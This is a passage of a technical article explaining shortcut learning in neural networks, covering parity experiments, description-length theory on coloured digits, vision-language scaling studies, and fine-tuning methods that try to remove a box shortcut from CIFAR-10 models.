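The shortcut part starts at log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and falls as the core part grows, because inputs where the two features agree need less from the shortcut once the core feature supports the same answer. When the core part overtakes the shortcut part, at about 1.81, accuracy on conflict inputs jumps from 0 to 100 percent, and average accuracy on data like the training set rises from 95 to 100 percent. In a real network the core part differs between inputs, so the change is more gradual.

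The 3-and-1 network also fits this pattern. With a core weight of 1, the best shortcut weight is 3 when the agreement rate is 98 percent. At 95 percent it is 2.17, which still makes the network misclassify every conflict input.

Higher agreement rates raise the core margin that a network needs before it stops following the shortcut:

| Agreement rate | Initial slowdown factor | Shortcut part before core learning | Parts meet at | Shortcut part settles near |
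|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.20 | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 2.94 | 1.81 | 1.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 4.60 | 2.64 | 2.30 |

The slowdown also eases as the core part grows. By the same arithmetic, the push on the core feature at 0.95 rises from 0.19 to about 0.44 times its value without a shortcut.

### The shortcut stays

The last column of the table gives the limit for a very large core part, which is half of log(p/(1 − p)). It is zero only when p is ½. At an agreement rate p of 0.95, changing the shortcut while keeping the core feature fixed would move the output by about 2.9, even when the network classifies every input correctly.

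Qiu and colleagues, however, write that the loss is lowest as the core part goes to infinity, and that the shortcut part then goes to zero. The two statements differ because once the core part is infinite, the loss is zero for any finite shortcut part, so zero is as good as 1.47 or any other value. While the core part is still growing, the best shortcut value stays close to 1.47. The shortcut's share of the margin does go to zero. On inputs where the two features agree, it is 20 percent when the core part is 6 and 9 percent when the core part is 15, which the researchers treat as a likely upper limit in practice. Their conclusion that shortcut weights "tend to converge to significant values" when the agreement rate is high fits the arithmetic better than their statement that the shortcut part goes to zero.

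The experiments show the same persistence. At high agreement rates, a probe could still decode the shortcut long after the network had learned the core feature, and the neurons that carried the shortcut kept large weights. A penalty on large weights did not remove the shortcut. At an agreement rate of about 0.6, both the decoded correlation and the weights fell as the core feature developed. A possible reason is that, in the calculation, the best shortcut part at 0.6 starts small and settles near 0.20.

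Training settings can change how well a network learns the core feature. *The Rich and the Simple* compared optimisers on the data of Qiu and colleagues, as well as on Dominoes, and found that on the Qiu data networks learned the core feature better with Adam than with SGD. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on several datasets, including parities with 10 percent conflict examples. They report that large learning rates make networks more robust to shortcuts and more responsive to core features, and link the effect to conflict examples that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

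### Separate groups of neurons

In the parity and staircase experiments, the hidden neurons split into two groups. Some developed large weights on the shortcut inputs early in training and kept them. The others had little weight on the shortcut at the start and later developed large weights on the core inputs. Reliance shifted mostly because these core neurons grew until their combined contribution exceeded that of the shortcut neurons, not because the shortcut neurons changed their function.

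Qiu and colleagues give a partial reason for this. If a neuron's weights on the core inputs are small enough compared with its weights on the shortcut inputs, and the core feature contributes equally to every example, the gradient on its core weights is exactly zero. The neuron then cannot switch to the core feature. A small network could therefore use up its neurons on the shortcut and have too few left for the core feature. In their proofs about later training, they assume this separation between shortcut neurons and core neurons, and they say it would be hard to prove.

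The separation helps explain last-layer retraining, since a new last layer can reduce the weights on one group of neurons without changing those on the other. In the parity network, refitting on balanced data raised the ratio of core to shortcut weights from 1.6 to 57.

The evidence for separate subnetworks is weaker in image networks. Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer of a Waterbirds network once to predict the bird and once to predict the background, then listed the neurons with large weights in each case. The bird list had 135 neurons, the background list had 72, and 6 were on both. On CelebA the lists had 149 and 134 neurons, with 12 in common. Random lists of the same sizes would share about 6 of the 1,622 active neurons in the Waterbirds network and about 14 of the 1,449 in the CelebA network. Qiu and colleagues read the small overlap as a sign of separate subnetworks, but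 it may show only that each refit needs few neurons.

Removing the shared neurons lowered core correlation only slightly, from 0.834 to 0.779 on Waterbirds and from 0.814 to 0.792 on CelebA, which shows that the network can work without them. This doesn't show that each remaining neuron responds to only one feature. Le and colleagues found mixed neurons in a skin-lesion network, which suggests that image networks often separate the features less cleanly.

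### A proof that follows the whole of training

Qiu and colleagues analyze each stage of training separately and assume that the earlier stage went as expected. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a result that covers a whole training run, starting from random weights, with both layers learning together. Their core feature is a parity of two inputs, their shortcut is a single input, and the other d − 3 inputs are noise. Their λ is the share of conflict examples, so it corresponds to 1 − p here.

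Each hidden neuron has weights on the inputs and one output weight. The proof divides training into three phases.

1. In Phase Ia, which is very short, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its output weight. Some shortcut weights have to cross zero first.
2. In Phase Ib, the shortcut weights grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to p − ½. The core weights can grow at a similar percentage rate, but they begin with a much smaller boost. By the end, the network's answer depends entirely on the shortcut for typical inputs.
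3. Phase II takes up most of training. Agreeing examples now have large margins, so they push less and the shortcut grows more slowly. Core weights grow more slowly too, by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the shortcut margin rises.

The theorem applies when the share of conflict examples is much smaller than 1/log d. After about as many training steps as a network would need to learn the two-input parity without a shortcut, accuracy approaches 100 percent on agreeing inputs and 0 percent on conflict inputs as d grows. This holds with high probability for a suitable network width, starting weights and learning rate.

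This doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues' finding that a network eventually learned the core parity at an agreement rate of 0.99, because the theorem describes the network after a set number of steps, not after much longer training. The theorem also requires the conflict share to shrink as d grows. As that share approaches zero, so does the factor 4p(1 − p) in the slowdown formula, and the delay grows without limit.

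Only Phase II of the proof requires conflict examples to be rare. In that phase, the shortcut grows at a rate proportional to p − φ(γ), where γ is the average size of the shortcut margin, and it stops growing when γ reaches log(p/(1 − p)). The shortcut part has the same value in the two-margin calculation before core learning. If conflict examples are rare enough, training ends before γ reaches this value. If their share stays constant as d grows, γ can exceed it, and the shortcut weights then shrink. The suppression of the core weights weakens, which may let the network learn the core feature later.

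LaBonte and Muthukumar call their evidence for this later learning preliminary. They simulated networks with 10 hidden neurons and 100 inputs. With 10 percent conflict examples, one run went through the theorem's three phases, and the core feature was strongly suppressed. With a large enough share of conflict examples, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several neurons picked up the core feature around step 500. These neurons had small shortcut weights, and the neurons with large shortcut weights had small core weights, as in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues. The network again kept some of the shortcut.

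They also proved a result for a simplified model of a single neuron, in which the core weight overtakes the shortcut weight after a time of

log(√γ* / starting core weight) / (2p(1 − p)γ*), with γ* = log(p/(1 − p))

Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With a starting core weight of 0.01, the formula gives a time of about 13 at an agreement rate of 0.9, 18 at 0.95 and 59 at 0.99. These are illustrative calculations from a model that is a rough guide at best. The model puts both features in one neuron, whereas the simulated networks used different neurons for each. Until the two weights meet, it also leaves out the effect of the growing core weight on the margins.

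### Why early mistakes can be a poor guide to conflict examples

If a network learns the shortcut first, its early mistakes should be on the conflict examples. Several correction methods rely on this to find those examples without group labels. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains an ordinary model with some regularisation, then trains a second model with more weight on the examples the first one got wrong. Such methods may still need group labels for a small validation set.

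The condition for this to work is easiest to see in Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. They give the shortcut a strength β_s and the core feature a strength β_c, and prove a result for networks in the "lazy" regime, whose weights barely move. If

β_s(2p − 1) > β_c

then there is an early period in which every agreeing example has an expected loss below log 2, the loss of a 50–50 guess, and every conflict example has one above it. At an agreement rate of 0.95, the shortcut has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. At 0.75, it has to be twice as strong. When the condition fails, the theorem no longer promises that early losses will separate the two groups.

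Qiu and colleagues tested how well early mistakes pick out conflict examples. They measured the overlap between the set A of examples that a method flagged and the set B of true conflict examples with the Jaccard score, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is 1 for a perfect match. The methods worked well on the parity data, where the network learns a simple shortcut long before the core feature. On two harder datasets, the best Jaccard score stayed below 0.5 at every stopping time. One was a staircase task with a shortcut of degree 10, a core of degree 14 and 60,000 examples. The other was a version of Dominoes that used photographs, with cat or dog as the core feature and truck or car as the shortcut.

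An invented example with 950 agreeing and 50 conflict examples shows why a mixed set of mistakes is a problem. If the early model follows the shortcut perfectly, it misclassifies exactly the 50 conflict examples, and counting each of them 19 times gives the two groups equal weight. If the model instead learns both features together, it might misclassify 95 agreeing examples whose shortcut is hard to read and only 30 conflict examples, because it already uses the core feature a little. Counting every mistake 19 times then gives the agreeing examples a weight of 2,660 and the conflict examples 590. The agreement rate falls only from 95 to 82 percent, so the shortcut remains useful to the second model.

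In the two-margin picture, early mistakes identify the conflict examples only while the shortcut part is large and the core part is still small for nearly all inputs. This period is long when the shortcut is simple and the core feature is difficult, but it can be short or absent when the two are similarly difficult, and then it is hard to know when to stop. Stopping too soon is also a risk. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the length of Phase I sets a minimum number of steps before *Just Train Twice* should collect its mistakes, because earlier mistakes may have little to do with the conflict examples.

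On the two hard datasets, retraining with extra weight on the flagged examples did not help. Even with examples chosen using the most accurate early-stopped model, worst-group accuracy was 42 percent on the staircase task and 53 percent on Dominoes. In a wider comparison of correction methods, core correlation ended between −0.31 and 0.28 on the staircase task, compared with 0.56 after ordinary training. On Dominoes it ended between −0.22 and 0.15, compared with 0.375.

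Refitting the last layer on balanced data, which requires group labels, did better than either, with core correlations of 0.62 and 0.55 on the two tasks. Networks trained on balanced data from the start reached 0.76 and 0.70, so the original network had learned only part of the core feature on each task.

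## Coloured digits: how the amount of data decides which feature is used

In the parity experiments, every training step used new examples, so a network that trained for longer also trained on more data. Marty and colleagues instead trained a new network to convergence on each of many training sets, from small to large, and recorded which feature its output relied on. They also proposed a theory that predicts the training-set sizes at which networks start to rely on a different feature. It treats learning as data compression, so that a network ends up with the rule that gives the shortest description of the training labels.

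### Labels as bits

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the same images, and the sender wants to transmit the labels. With two equally common labels, each one costs 1 bit, so 1,000 labels cost 1,000 bits. If some rule predicts the labels, the sender can state the rule once and then send only corrections:

total bits = bits to state the rule + N × bits per label to correct its errors

Here N is the number of examples. The minimum description length principle is to choose the rule with the smallest total. If a rule is right with probability p and nothing else helps to predict its errors, the correction cost per label is

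H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For a rule that is right 95 percent of the time, confirming a correct prediction takes 0.074 bits and correcting a wrong one takes 4.32 bits, which averages 0.286 bits per label. A perfect rule needs no more bits after the sender has stated it, and a coin flip needs 1 bit per label. The average number of correction bits per label is the average loss from ordinary training, measured in bits.

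A shortcut rule takes few bits to state but needs corrections, while a core rule takes more bits to state and needs fewer. If the core rule is always right and the shortcut is right with probability p, the two totals are equal when

N = (bits to state the core rule − bits to state the shortcut rule) / H(p)

Above that number of examples, the core rule gives the shorter description. In general, the switch happens when the number of examples equals the extra bits needed to state the core rule divided by the bits it saves per example. The table uses an invented figure of 2,000 for these extra bits.

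| Shortcut right | Bits saved per example | Core rule wins above | Conflict examples at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.811 | 2,500 examples | 620 |
| 95% | 0.286 | 7,000 | 350 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 25,000 | 250 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 175,000 | 175 |
| 100% | 0 | never | none |

The size of the training set at the switch grows 70-fold between the first row and the fourth, but the number of conflict examples in it falls only from about 620 to 175. This suggests that the total number of conflict examples matters more than their share of the set. The last row is consistent with the Dominoes results at perfect agreement.

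The slowdown factor from the parity experiments follows a similar pattern with different numbers. At an agreement rate of 0.99, it gives a 25-fold slowdown, while the formula here implies that 12 times as many examples are needed. The two should not match exactly, because the slowdown factor describes only the start of core learning. The proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar is also consistent with this pattern, since a nearly perfect shortcut increases the amount of data their network needs.

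### Measuring the complexity of a rule

A trained network is a list of weights rather than a short written rule, so it has no obvious length in bits. Marty and colleagues estimated the length with prequential coding, which sends the labels in blocks. The sender trains a network on the labels sent so far and uses it to encode the next block. The receiver can train the same network on the same labels, so the sender doesn't need to send the weights.

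Labels in the early blocks take more bits to encode because the network has learned little. The bits used above the network's final rate measure how much information it needed to learn the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first 1,000 labels take 1 bit each, the next 1,000 take 0.6 bits each, the next 2,000 take 0.2 bits each, and later labels take 0 bits. The rule's complexity is then 1,000 + 600 + 400 = 2,000 bits. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

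To measure one feature at a time, the researchers built training sets with every other feature shuffled, so that only the chosen one could predict the label. They also counted partly learned versions of each rule as candidates, such as a digit rule that captures rough shapes but not handwriting details.

A proof in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) gives some support to this use of prequential coding. It shows that the number of bits needed to send the labels block by block exceeds the number needed to send them with the final network, on average, by at least the description length of the trained weights. The difference is therefore an upper bound on that length and may overstate a rule's complexity. The proof also assumes that the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. When some labels are wrong, a network that uses a digit rule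 meets this assumption only if it also memorises the exceptions.

### Colour against shape

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits from EMNIST, a larger version of MNIST. The network had to classify each digit as below 5 or as 5 and above. The shape of the digit was the core feature. Each image belonged to one of two environments, much as real images might come from two hospitals or two cameras. In the first environment, digits with one label were green and those with the other were red. In the second, the colours were swapped.

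The researchers controlled how useful colour was by changing the mix of environments. In their first scenario, a quarter of the images came from the second environment, so a network that used only colour and assumed every image came from the first would be right 75 percent of the time. Shape always gave the right label. The network was small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and started from random weights. The researchers averaged ten runs for each training set of up to 500 images and three runs for each larger one.

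They measured reliance on each feature by shuffling it across the test images and recording how much accuracy fell. Shuffling the colours reduced accuracy more when the training set was small, while shuffling the digits reduced it more when the training set was larger. This change happened close to the training set size at which the compression calculation switched from the colour rule to the digit rule.

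They then repeated the comparison while varying how often colour matched the label, how many labels were wrong, and how complex an additional shortcut was. Across these settings, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. In the paper's plot, the points also lie near the line of perfect agreement. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because it could be that high even if every prediction were too large by the same factor.

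The result is strong evidence that the two quantities in the formula, complexity and bits saved, control the switch. It is weaker evidence that networks minimise description length, because the complexity figures come from learning curves, so a rule counts as complex if this kind of network needs many examples to learn it alone. The experiment shows that learning curves for separate features predict which feature the network uses when both are available. This is useful and not obvious, but it is a narrower claim than the theory makes.

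The trained networks also shifted more gradually than in the theory. The theory compares complete rules, so its predicted rule changes all at once at the crossover size, whereas the networks relied on both features around that size.

### From the core feature back to a shortcut

In the first scenario, more data always helps because the core rule is also the most accurate one. This is not the case in the second scenario. Marty and colleagues flipped 15 percent of the labels at random, which limits any rule based on shape to 85 percent accuracy. They split the images equally between the two environments, so colour alone did not predict the label. They also added a watermark, a pattern of black and white pixels in the last column of the image. Each environment had its own bank of 50 random patterns.

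The watermark does not predict the label by itself either, but it identifies the environment, which determines how the colour relates to the label. The researchers chose each colour to match the label after flipping, so a network that uses the watermark and the colour together can predict even the flipped labels. To do so, it has to memorise which environment each of the 100 patterns belongs to. Together, the watermark and the colour form a complex shortcut that predicts the training labels better than the core feature does.

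As the training sets grew, reliance on the digit, the core feature, rose, peaked at intermediate sizes and then fell as the networks began to use the watermark. Using the watermark raises the maximum accuracy on new images from the same two environments from 85 to 100 percent. In an environment with new watermarks, however, the network cannot use them to interpret the colours. If the watermarks are shuffled, a network that relies entirely on the watermark and colour together will misidentify the environment half of the time and score 50 percent, compared with 85 percent for a network that uses the digit.

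An invented example with all three rules shows how the two shifts are related. Suppose that 5 percent of the labels are flipped and colour matches the label 75 percent of the time. The colour rule takes 100 bits to state, the digit rule 2,100 bits, and the rule that combines colour with watermarks 12,100 bits. The table gives the total description length in bits.

| Training examples | Colour | Digit | Colour with watermark |
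|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **911** | 2,386 | 12,100 |
| 10,000 | 8,213 | **4,964** | 12,100 |
| 100,000 | 81,228 | 30,740 | **12,100** |

The digit rule gives the shortest description of the data between about 3,800 and 35,000 examples, limits that Marty and colleagues call N_min and N_max. Below N_min there is too little data to justify the length of the digit rule, and above N_max there is enough to justify the length of the complex shortcut.

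This window, in which the digit rule is best, would not exist if the watermarks were easy enough for the combined rule to take only 3,000 bits. The shortest description would then go directly from colour to colour with watermark, at about 3,600 examples. If no labels are flipped, the window has no upper end, because the digit rule makes no errors for the watermark to correct and the complex shortcut never saves any bits. The shift back to a shortcut therefore requires a core feature that predicts the training labels imperfectly, for example because some labels are wrong or the images are blurred. Both are common in medical data.

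Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the amount of training data can regularise a network by keeping it in the range where it uses the core feature. This would be hard to apply, because accuracy on ordinary held-out data keeps rising past the upper limit, N_max, and so can't be used to find it. Finding N_max requires test images on which the shortcut fails, and anyone who has such images can use them in other ways, such as fitting a new last layer.

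The researchers measured the network's output but did not fit probes to its activations, so the digit's shape may still be decodable after the second shift, even though the network no longer uses it.

### Rules that use two features at once

The theory compares only rules that each use a separate set of features, which Marty and colleagues list as its main limitation. This matters because a rule can also use the core feature and the shortcut together.

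In the three-rule example, the digit and the colour point to the same label on 72.5 percent of images, and that label is right 98 percent of the time. When they disagree, the digit is right 86 percent of the time. A rule that uses both needs 0.249 bits of corrections per label, compared with 0.286 for the digit alone. If the combined rule takes 2,200 bits to state, the sum of the bits for the two separate rules, it gives a shorter total description than the colour rule above about 3,700 examples. The digit rule gives a shorter description than the colour rule only above 3,800 examples, so it is never the shortest of the three.

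The combined rule follows the digit whenever the two features conflict, so shuffling the digits would do much more damage than shuffling the colours, though colour still affects the confidence of its predictions. The parity networks also kept part of the shortcut. Compression gives a reason to keep it, because a shortcut that takes few bits to describe continues to save bits when labels are noisy. In the first scenario, where the digits are never wrong, colour helps only until the network has fully learned the shapes, which may be why the observed shift is gradual.

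The benchmark is also simple. The handwriting is real, but the researchers added the colours and watermarks themselves, and they used one small network with one optimiser, AdamW. They kept it simple because estimating complexity requires training a network from scratch for every block size. Other choices can move a network between features without any change in the amount of data:

- *Optimiser.* The advantage of Adam over SGD in *The Rich and the Simple* appeared even when the two had reached a comparable training loss.
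- *Learning rate.* On coloured digits, the high learning rates that Barsbey and colleagues recommend produced large weight updates that reset a growing reliance on colour.
- *Network size.* Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, trained networks of different sizes on synthetic data. When the core feature was hard to learn but perfectly accurate, larger networks relied less on the shortcut. When the core feature was noisy, larger networks relied on it more, especially with few examples that broke the correlation.

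None of these findings directly contradicts the theory, because Marty and colleagues define complexity relative to a particular network and training procedure. A different optimiser would give different learning curves and therefore a different predicted switch, but someone would have to measure those curves before the theory could predict how the switch would move.

### Evidence from other data

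The idea that the best solution changes with the amount of data is older than this work. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) traces it to Sumio Watanabe's 2009 statistical theory, in which the preferred balance between a model's error and its complexity can reverse suddenly as the amount of data grows.

The closest independent parallel to the shift back comes from transformers, the type of network behind language models. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a mixture of tasks. In one version, each task was an urn with its own mix of coloured balls, and the network had to predict the next ball from the earlier draws. It could memorise the urns in the training mixture or estimate the proportions from the draws alone, which also works for new urns. With a moderate number of urns, the networks first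 behaved as if they were estimating and later as if they had memorised. Every training step used newly generated sequences, so longer training meant more data.

A formula that weighs each strategy's error against its complexity closely predicted these changes, including under conditions not used to fit its three free parameters. It models the network's behaviour as a weighted average of the two strategies, which fits the gradual shifts on coloured digits better than a sudden switch between them would.

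Larger image models benefit from more data but show no clear sign of the reversal. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public models that, like CLIP, learn to match images with captions. It tested them on CelebA and on UrbanCars, where the task is to classify a car as an urban or a country type, and the shortcuts are the background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow. Models trained on more images tended to have higher worst-group accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars. For the number of weights, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.05.

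Models trained on CommonPool, a set of unfiltered web images that comes in several sizes, give a rough view of the trend.

| CommonPool images | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 3.8% | 21.2% |
| 128 million | 23.8% | 40.7% |
| 1 billion | 54.0% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 60.8% |

Between 1 and 12.8 billion images, ordinary accuracy rose by 21 points, while worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars levelled off rather than reversing. It changed by about one point, far less than the variation between models. The models may also differ in network design. The study cannot rule out a shift back to complex shortcuts, because neither test includes anything like the watermark.

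Which data a network trains on can matter as much as the amount. In *When More is Less* (2023), Compton, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays, first on images from one hospital and then on images from two. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 43 percent of the 108 comparisons, even though the test images came from the same two hospitals. Disease rates differed between hospitals, so a network could use the hospital as a shortcut to predict disease, as in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where worst-group accuracy fell, accuracy rose on the groups that the shortcut classifies correctly and fell on the others.

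To separate the effect of quantity, the researchers cut the combined sets to the size of the single-hospital ones. Worst-group accuracy then fell in 51 percent of comparisons, up from 43 percent with the full combined sets, so having more images from the same mixture of hospitals made a drop less common. The compression account predicts this for a shortcut as easy to learn as hospital identity.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes a related problem, shortcuts in large robot datasets, to combining many smaller collections that differ from each other but vary little internally. If each collection has its own camera angle and its own tasks, the angle reveals the task. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because they contain no conflict examples and a core rule would still save no bits. Overlap between collections weakens the correlation between angle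 and task.

Pretraining changes the other side of the formula, the number of bits needed to state a rule. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already contains much of the structure that a complex rule needs, so the rule takes fewer additional bits. If pretraining cut the extra bits needed for the core rule from 2,000 to 500, the switch at 95 percent agreement would come at about 1,750 examples instead of 7,000. This fits an older result from *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), which found that more pretraining data helped models generalise from training examples that contradict a shortcut, particularly when such examples were scarce. But pretraining can also reduce the bits needed for a complex shortcut, which would lower the upper end of the window as well as the lower one.

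## CIFAR-10 with an added box: fine-tuning that leaves the shortcut in place

The networks that sorted coloured digits were trained from scratch on each training set. Most networks in practical use are also fine-tuned, meaning that after learning one dataset they train further on another, usually smaller, one. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) tested an obvious remedy for a learned shortcut, fine-tuning the network on images without the shortcut, and found that this often leaves the shortcut in place.

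The researchers added a box of 3 by 3 pixels to between 60 and 90 percent of the training images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as planes and cats. The class always determined where the box went, so the box is the shortcut and the photographed object is the core feature. The other images had no box, so the network also had to learn something about the objects. After training a ResNet-18 on 47,500 of these images, the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,500 different photographs without boxes.

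### Four test sets

Neither training stage includes conflict inputs, so only the test images can show which feature the network follows when the two disagree. Lubana and colleagues made four versions of the test set. The table gives the expected scores for two idealised networks that both recognise objects in plain photographs with accuracy a.

| Test set | What the images contain | Uses only the object | Follows the box whenever there is one |
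|---|---|---|---|
| No box | The plain photograph | a | a |
| Box | A box in the right place for the object | a | 100% |
| Random box | A box in a random place | a | 10% |
| Random image | A box and a random photograph, with the box's class counted as correct | 10% | 100% |

The set without boxes cannot tell the two networks apart, just as photographs without any ground did not expose the 3-and-1 network.

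In the last two sets, each image is a photograph of one class with a box for another, except for about one in ten where the two match by chance. The correct answer is the object's class in one set and the box's class in the other. The sum of the two scores is therefore roughly the share of answers that followed either the object or the box. It can reach at most about 110 percent, because an answer that matches both is counted twice.

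### The scores after fine-tuning

These are the results when 90 percent of the original training images had a box. The last row shows a network trained from scratch on the 2,500 box-free images.

| Method | No box | Box | Random box | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 67.2% | 95.4% | 49.6% | 46.6% |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 64.7% | 97.9% | 15.3% | 90.7% |
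| New last layer | 59.3% | 70.7% | 24.6% | 40.7% |
| New last layer, then all layers | 59.7% | 56.6% | 19.8% | 37.8% |
| The researchers' own method | 67.9% | 72.5% | 68.1% | 13.1% |
| From scratch | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.5% | 9.7% |

With a small learning rate, the fine-tuned network behaves almost exactly like the idealised box-follower. A medium rate reduces its reliance on the box, but a misplaced box still lowers accuracy by almost 18 points. On photographs without a box, the two networks perform about equally well.

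With last-layer retraining, by contrast, the scores in the last two columns add up to only 65 percent, so at least a third of the answers matched neither the object nor the box. A misplaced box evidently disturbs the activations that the new layer uses, even when the network doesn't answer with the box's class.

The network trained from scratch does not rely on the box, but it scores about 20 points lower on plain photographs than the fine-tuned networks. Those networks learned useful features of objects in the first round of training, and the difficulty is to keep these features while removing their reliance on the box.

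Surprisingly, after medium-rate fine-tuning, the network depended less on the box when more of its original training images had one. The score with random boxes was 23.6 percent when 60 percent of the images had a box, and 49.6 percent when 90 percent did. This is probably because the 60 percent network had already learned to classify plain photographs from 19,000 examples, so the fine-tuning images produced small errors and changed the network little. The 90 percent network had only 4,750 such examples and had more to learn. The researchers give a similar explanation for the case in which every image has a box. They say that network learns nothing about objects, so fine-tuning has to change how it works.

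### Straight lines between networks

Lubana and colleagues connect these results to the geometry of the loss. A network's weights are a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are weights. For two networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the points on the straight line between them are

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, for t from 0 to 1

The two networks are linearly connected on a dataset if the loss L never rises above the straight-line mixture of the losses at the two ends:

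L(θ(t)) ≤ (1 − t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂) for every t

If both networks have low loss and are linearly connected, every weighted average of their weights also has low loss. If the loss instead rises at some of these averages, the rise is called a loss barrier.

Two networks can compute the same function and have a barrier between them. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with their connections, leaves the output unchanged, but averaging the weights of the original and the swapped copy blends unrelated neurons. The researchers therefore also reordered one network's neurons to match the other's activations as closely as possible before checking for a barrier along the line between them.

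They call a network invariant to a feature if randomising that feature doesn't raise the network's loss, and they call two networks mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same features. They conjecture that if a loss barrier remains on the straight line between two low-loss networks, even after reordering their neurons, the networks are not mechanistically similar and so use different features.

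The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and a VGG-13, an older image network, on box-free photographs for 100 epochs. At small and medium learning rates, each fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to its starting point on images with boxes and responded to misplaced boxes much as before. At a large rate, a loss barrier appeared between the network and its starting point, and it stopped responding to the box. No low-loss straight line connected networks trained with boxes to networks trained separately without them, but the researchers could find low-loss curved paths. They also cite contemporary work that found a similar pattern in language models.

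The three-step proof covers a network with one hidden layer and two features that each predict the label perfectly, though one needs more cuts than the other to separate the classes.

1. If a straight line of zero loss joins two networks, then for every training input the same hidden neurons must be active in both.
2. Gradient descent leads each network to use only the simplest feature that predicts its training labels.
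3. Neurons that compute a feature with many cuts are active on a different share of inputs from neurons that compute a feature with few, so no reordering can match them.

This shows that networks using features of unequal complexity can't be linearly connected, which is the converse of the conjecture. Lubana and colleagues use both directions. When they conclude that a fine-tuned network still uses the box because it is linearly connected to the original, they rely on the direction they proved, and they proved it only for a much simpler network. Their method of changing a network's features by creating a barrier relies on the conjecture itself, which rests on the experiments. They also accept that networks using different features of the same complexity could be linearly connected, though they think this unlikely in practice.

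### A loss that creates a barrier

Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, minimises a sum of three parts:

loss = L_clean + L_barrier + (1/K) · L_invariance

where K is the number of classes.

- L_clean is the ordinary classification loss on the 2,500 box-free images.
- L_barrier is the average of |1 − L(θ(t))|, where L is the loss on images with boxes and θ(t) is a randomly chosen point on the line between the current weights and the original ones. Minimising it pushes the loss along the line towards 1, which is a barrier. The target of 1 is needed because the loss could otherwise grow without limit.
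- L_invariance compares the activations just before the last layer. For each class, it takes the average over images with boxes and the average over images without them, and adds up the squared distances between the two.

The barrier part moves the network away from its old solution, and the invariance part selects a new one in which the box makes little difference. Without the barrier part, the network in the 90 percent case still relied on the box. It scored 89.6 percent with the box in the right place, compared with 67.8 percent without a box and 65.1 percent with random boxes. A correct box still settled many doubtful cases, although a misplaced one rarely overruled the object. The last two scores alone make the network look nearly independent of the box, so this reliance would not have been visible from accuracy on conflict inputs alone.

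Without the invariance part, the network could learn to answer against the shortcut, as it did on a version of Dominoes where the shortcut was an attached picture of clothing. In the 90 percent case, the network scored 66 percent on photographs alone but only 21.2 percent when the clothing correctly indicated the class.

The full method works less well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The colour of the box gave the first digit of the class number, and its position gave the second. With boxes on 90 percent of the training images, the network scored 28.5 percent on images without a box and 72.9 percent on images with a correct one, so it still relied heavily on the box.

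The comparison also favours the new method because its barrier and invariance parts use images with boxes, whereas the competing methods used only the 2,500 box-free images for fine-tuning. Part of the improvement may come from the extra data and not from the geometry.

The simplest alternative is a higher learning rate. Lubana and colleagues used initial rates of 0.001 and 0.01 in the comparison, and 0.1 for training from scratch. They left out results for large rates because these often gave poor accuracy on plain photographs, though they made the network insensitive to the box. With so few images, a rate high enough to remove the shortcut also removes much of the benefit of fine-tuning. Adjusting the rate layer by layer might help, but Tsoy and Konstantinov argue from their measurements that any such scheme has to suit the dataset and architecture.

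### Why last-layer retraining works on Waterbirds but not here

Retraining the last layer corrected most of the Waterbirds errors, but on the box images, a misplaced box could still easily mislead the network. The most plausible explanation is that Lubana and colleagues retrained on images with no box, whereas the balanced Waterbirds set still showed the birds against backgrounds.

The 3-and-1 network's score is 3s + c. On photographs without any ground, s is 0, so the loss doesn't depend on the ground's weight and training leaves it at 3. On balanced data, training pushes the ground's weight down and the animal's up, with average pushes of about −0.43 and +0.45. Similarly, balanced data penalize the weight given to the box, while box-free data don't.

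The argument for last-layer retraining is slightly different because this method discards the old weights. Suppose one activation is c + 3s and another is c, where c now stands for the object and s for the box. On box-free images, both activations equal c, so a new layer trained from zero gives them the same weight w. When a box appears, the score is w(c + 3s) + wc = w(2c + 3s), so a misplaced box outweighs the object. If the new layer is instead trained on images with randomly placed boxes, the loss is lowest when it uses only the second activation.

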